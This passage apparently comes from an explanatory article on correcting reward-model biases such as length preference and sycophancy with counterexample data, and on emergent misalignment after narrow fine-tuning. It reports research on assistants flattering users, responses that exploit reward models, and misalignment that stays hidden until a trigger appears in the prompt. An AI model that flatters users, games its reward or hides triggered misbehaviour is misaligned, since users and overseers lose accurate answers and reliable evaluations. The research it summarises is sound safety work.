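They then used each reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained an assistant to favour the best ones. With the repaired reward model, the assistant's average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Its win rate against GPT-4, as scored by the benchmark's automated judge, rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, or from 33.5% to 52.5% after an adjustment for length.

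Borrowed responses mainly teach a reward model to check relevance, and are less useful for teaching it which of two relevant answers is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified five attributes that make a response good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrote responses to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. Crome also pairs responses with unrelated questions and labels them as ties. It needs no list of biases, but its attributes must cover most of what makes a response good, since incomplete edits can teach a model to ignore whatever they leave unchanged.

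Srivastava and colleagues expanded about 60,000 preference pairs into a training set about 3.5 times as large. They compared it with a similarly enlarged set made by Liu's method. The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three runs. reWordBench alters RewardBench's examples in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as by adding the phrase "and true is true" from the NLI stress tests.

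| Training data | Same source as training | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| With borrowed responses | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| With Crome's pairs | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

As in Kaushik's results on film reviews, performance changed little on the original kind of data and improved more elsewhere. The two enlarged sets were similar in size, so the amount of data doesn't explain Crome's lead over borrowed responses. The quality of the rewriting model may explain part of it. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did the rewriting, Crome's lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Crome also did worse than borrowed responses in some categories. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two using three base models and two kinds of reward model, and Crome was behind on difficult chat questions in three of the six comparisons.

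### What 2026 has added

Several methods from 2026 automate the search for biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, selects those unrelated to quality, and adds the corresponding features to rejected responses. The resulting pairs resemble Bharadwaj's, but nobody has to name the bias in advance. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, and measures how much its lead over the rejected response changes.

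*HARVE* (2026) uses counterexamples to edit a reward model directly instead of training it further. It introduces 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and one that exploits the reward model, covering 13 kinds of exploit. From a small set of these pairs, the method finds directions in the model's internal representations that are associated with the exploits, and removes them from the layer that computes the score. The paper reports that this beat fine-tuning across eight reward models without harming their general ability.

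Removing a direction doesn't always work, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried it for sycophancy in five reward models on four datasets. The paper measured how often a model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one suggested by the user. This rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 comparisons, but in one it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if a repair makes length less rewarding, the assistant can learn to exploit correlated features instead, most likely sycophancy and a confident tone. It also cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

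### Training the assistant itself

Developers can also train the assistant directly on counterexamples. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this to reduce sycophancy in Flan-PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. They turned labelled examples from 17 datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt came from an imaginary user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the user's opinion did not help predict it.

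They started with 100,000 examples and removed those whose claims the model misjudged when no user opinion was given. This filter mattered because a model that can't judge a claim has no intended feature to use in place of the user's opinion. The 62-billion-parameter model almost always rejected false sums after filtered training, even when the user endorsed them, but behaved erratically without the filter. The smallest model always agreed with the false sums after training, with or without the filter.

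The trained models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. Training took only 1,000 steps and used five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by −1.6% to +0.6%, no more than they did after further ordinary training.

All the sums in the test were false, so a model with the reversed heuristic of always disagreeing would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out true sums because the models couldn't reliably recognise them. The balanced training data makes this heuristic less likely but doesn't rule it out.

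### When narrow training spreads too far

In the NLI experiments, it usually helped when the effects of training spread beyond the training examples, as when examples of one construction improved BERT on others. In assistants, this spread can be harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants to write insecure code. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model give harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power or social views, unrelated to code. Later studies produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

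Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread of misalignment after narrow training varies between questions, and that a model's internal representations before that training partly predict where misalignment will appear. This is consistent with the explanation for BERT's transfer, in which a small training set changes how a model uses what it already represents.

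There is little evidence on set size, since most of these datasets have thousands of examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses 4,100 training examples for each combination of subject and task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) requires at least 4,000, so that a weak effect is less likely to be due to too little data. This precaution doesn't show that 4,000 are necessary.

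Mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful fish recipes and the rest harmless recipes without fish. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to the standard questions. Misaligned answers appeared when the prompts contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and became more common as the harmful share rose.

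*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a similar split when harmful medical examples came with a trigger in the prompt. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen 2.5 14B, in per cent. (The benign proportion is presumably relative to the harmful data, since the model still learned the harmful behaviour at 100%.)

| Benign data | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
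|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 19.2 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 18.5 |

Replay kept classifiers from forgetting their original task, but here benign data removed little of the new behaviour. A developer who trains an assistant on a narrow repair set should therefore test it on both general prompts and prompts that resemble the repair set.

Inoculation prompting, a technique from 2025, also aims to limit unwanted spread. It adds an explicit instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to show that behaviour when the instruction is absent. It differs from inoculation by fine-tuning, which is used to diagnose why a model fails.

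### How far the comparison with NLI holds

In both settings, the basic problem is that the model relies too much on a shortcut feature, and overcorrection is a risk. Bharadwaj's results with 500 to 1,000 pairs also suggest that a pretrained reward model can change its behaviour after relatively few counterexamples.

Correct labels are much less certain for preferences than for entailment. Grammar determines whether "The judge called the lawyer" entails that the lawyer called the judge, but no comparable rule determines how long an answer should be. People preferred the longer version in about a third of Bharadwaj's length pairs. Even excluding ties and three-way splits, agreement between annotators ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. A repair should therefore aim to match human preference rates for each kind of question, which developers have to measure.

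Training an assistant also magnifies the effect of the reward model's remaining mistakes. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both search for responses with high scores, whereas an NLI test set doesn't change in response to the classifier. If a reward model greatly overrates 1% of an assistant's responses, a set of 64 responses has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47% chance of containing at least one of them, which would then probably be selected.

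Srivastava's safety test shows this pressure. As the number of candidate responses rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model. With Crome, it still rose from 32.2% to 39.4%. The same pressure may affect sycophancy, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that for many prompts containing a misconception, reward models score agreement higher than correction on average.

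A fixed set of counterexamples covers only the mistakes its makers anticipated. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) instead searches for responses that fool the reward model and adds them to its training data. The paper reports that this made reward models harder to exploit and improved the assistants trained with them.

Free-form answers also make it harder to check a repair. An NLI model chooses one of three labels, so ruling out a wrong one leaves only two. An assistant that stops padding its answers could become clearer, leave out important details or start flattering the user. Researchers often use language models to judge such changes, but these judges are also biased. The three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred sycophantic responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.
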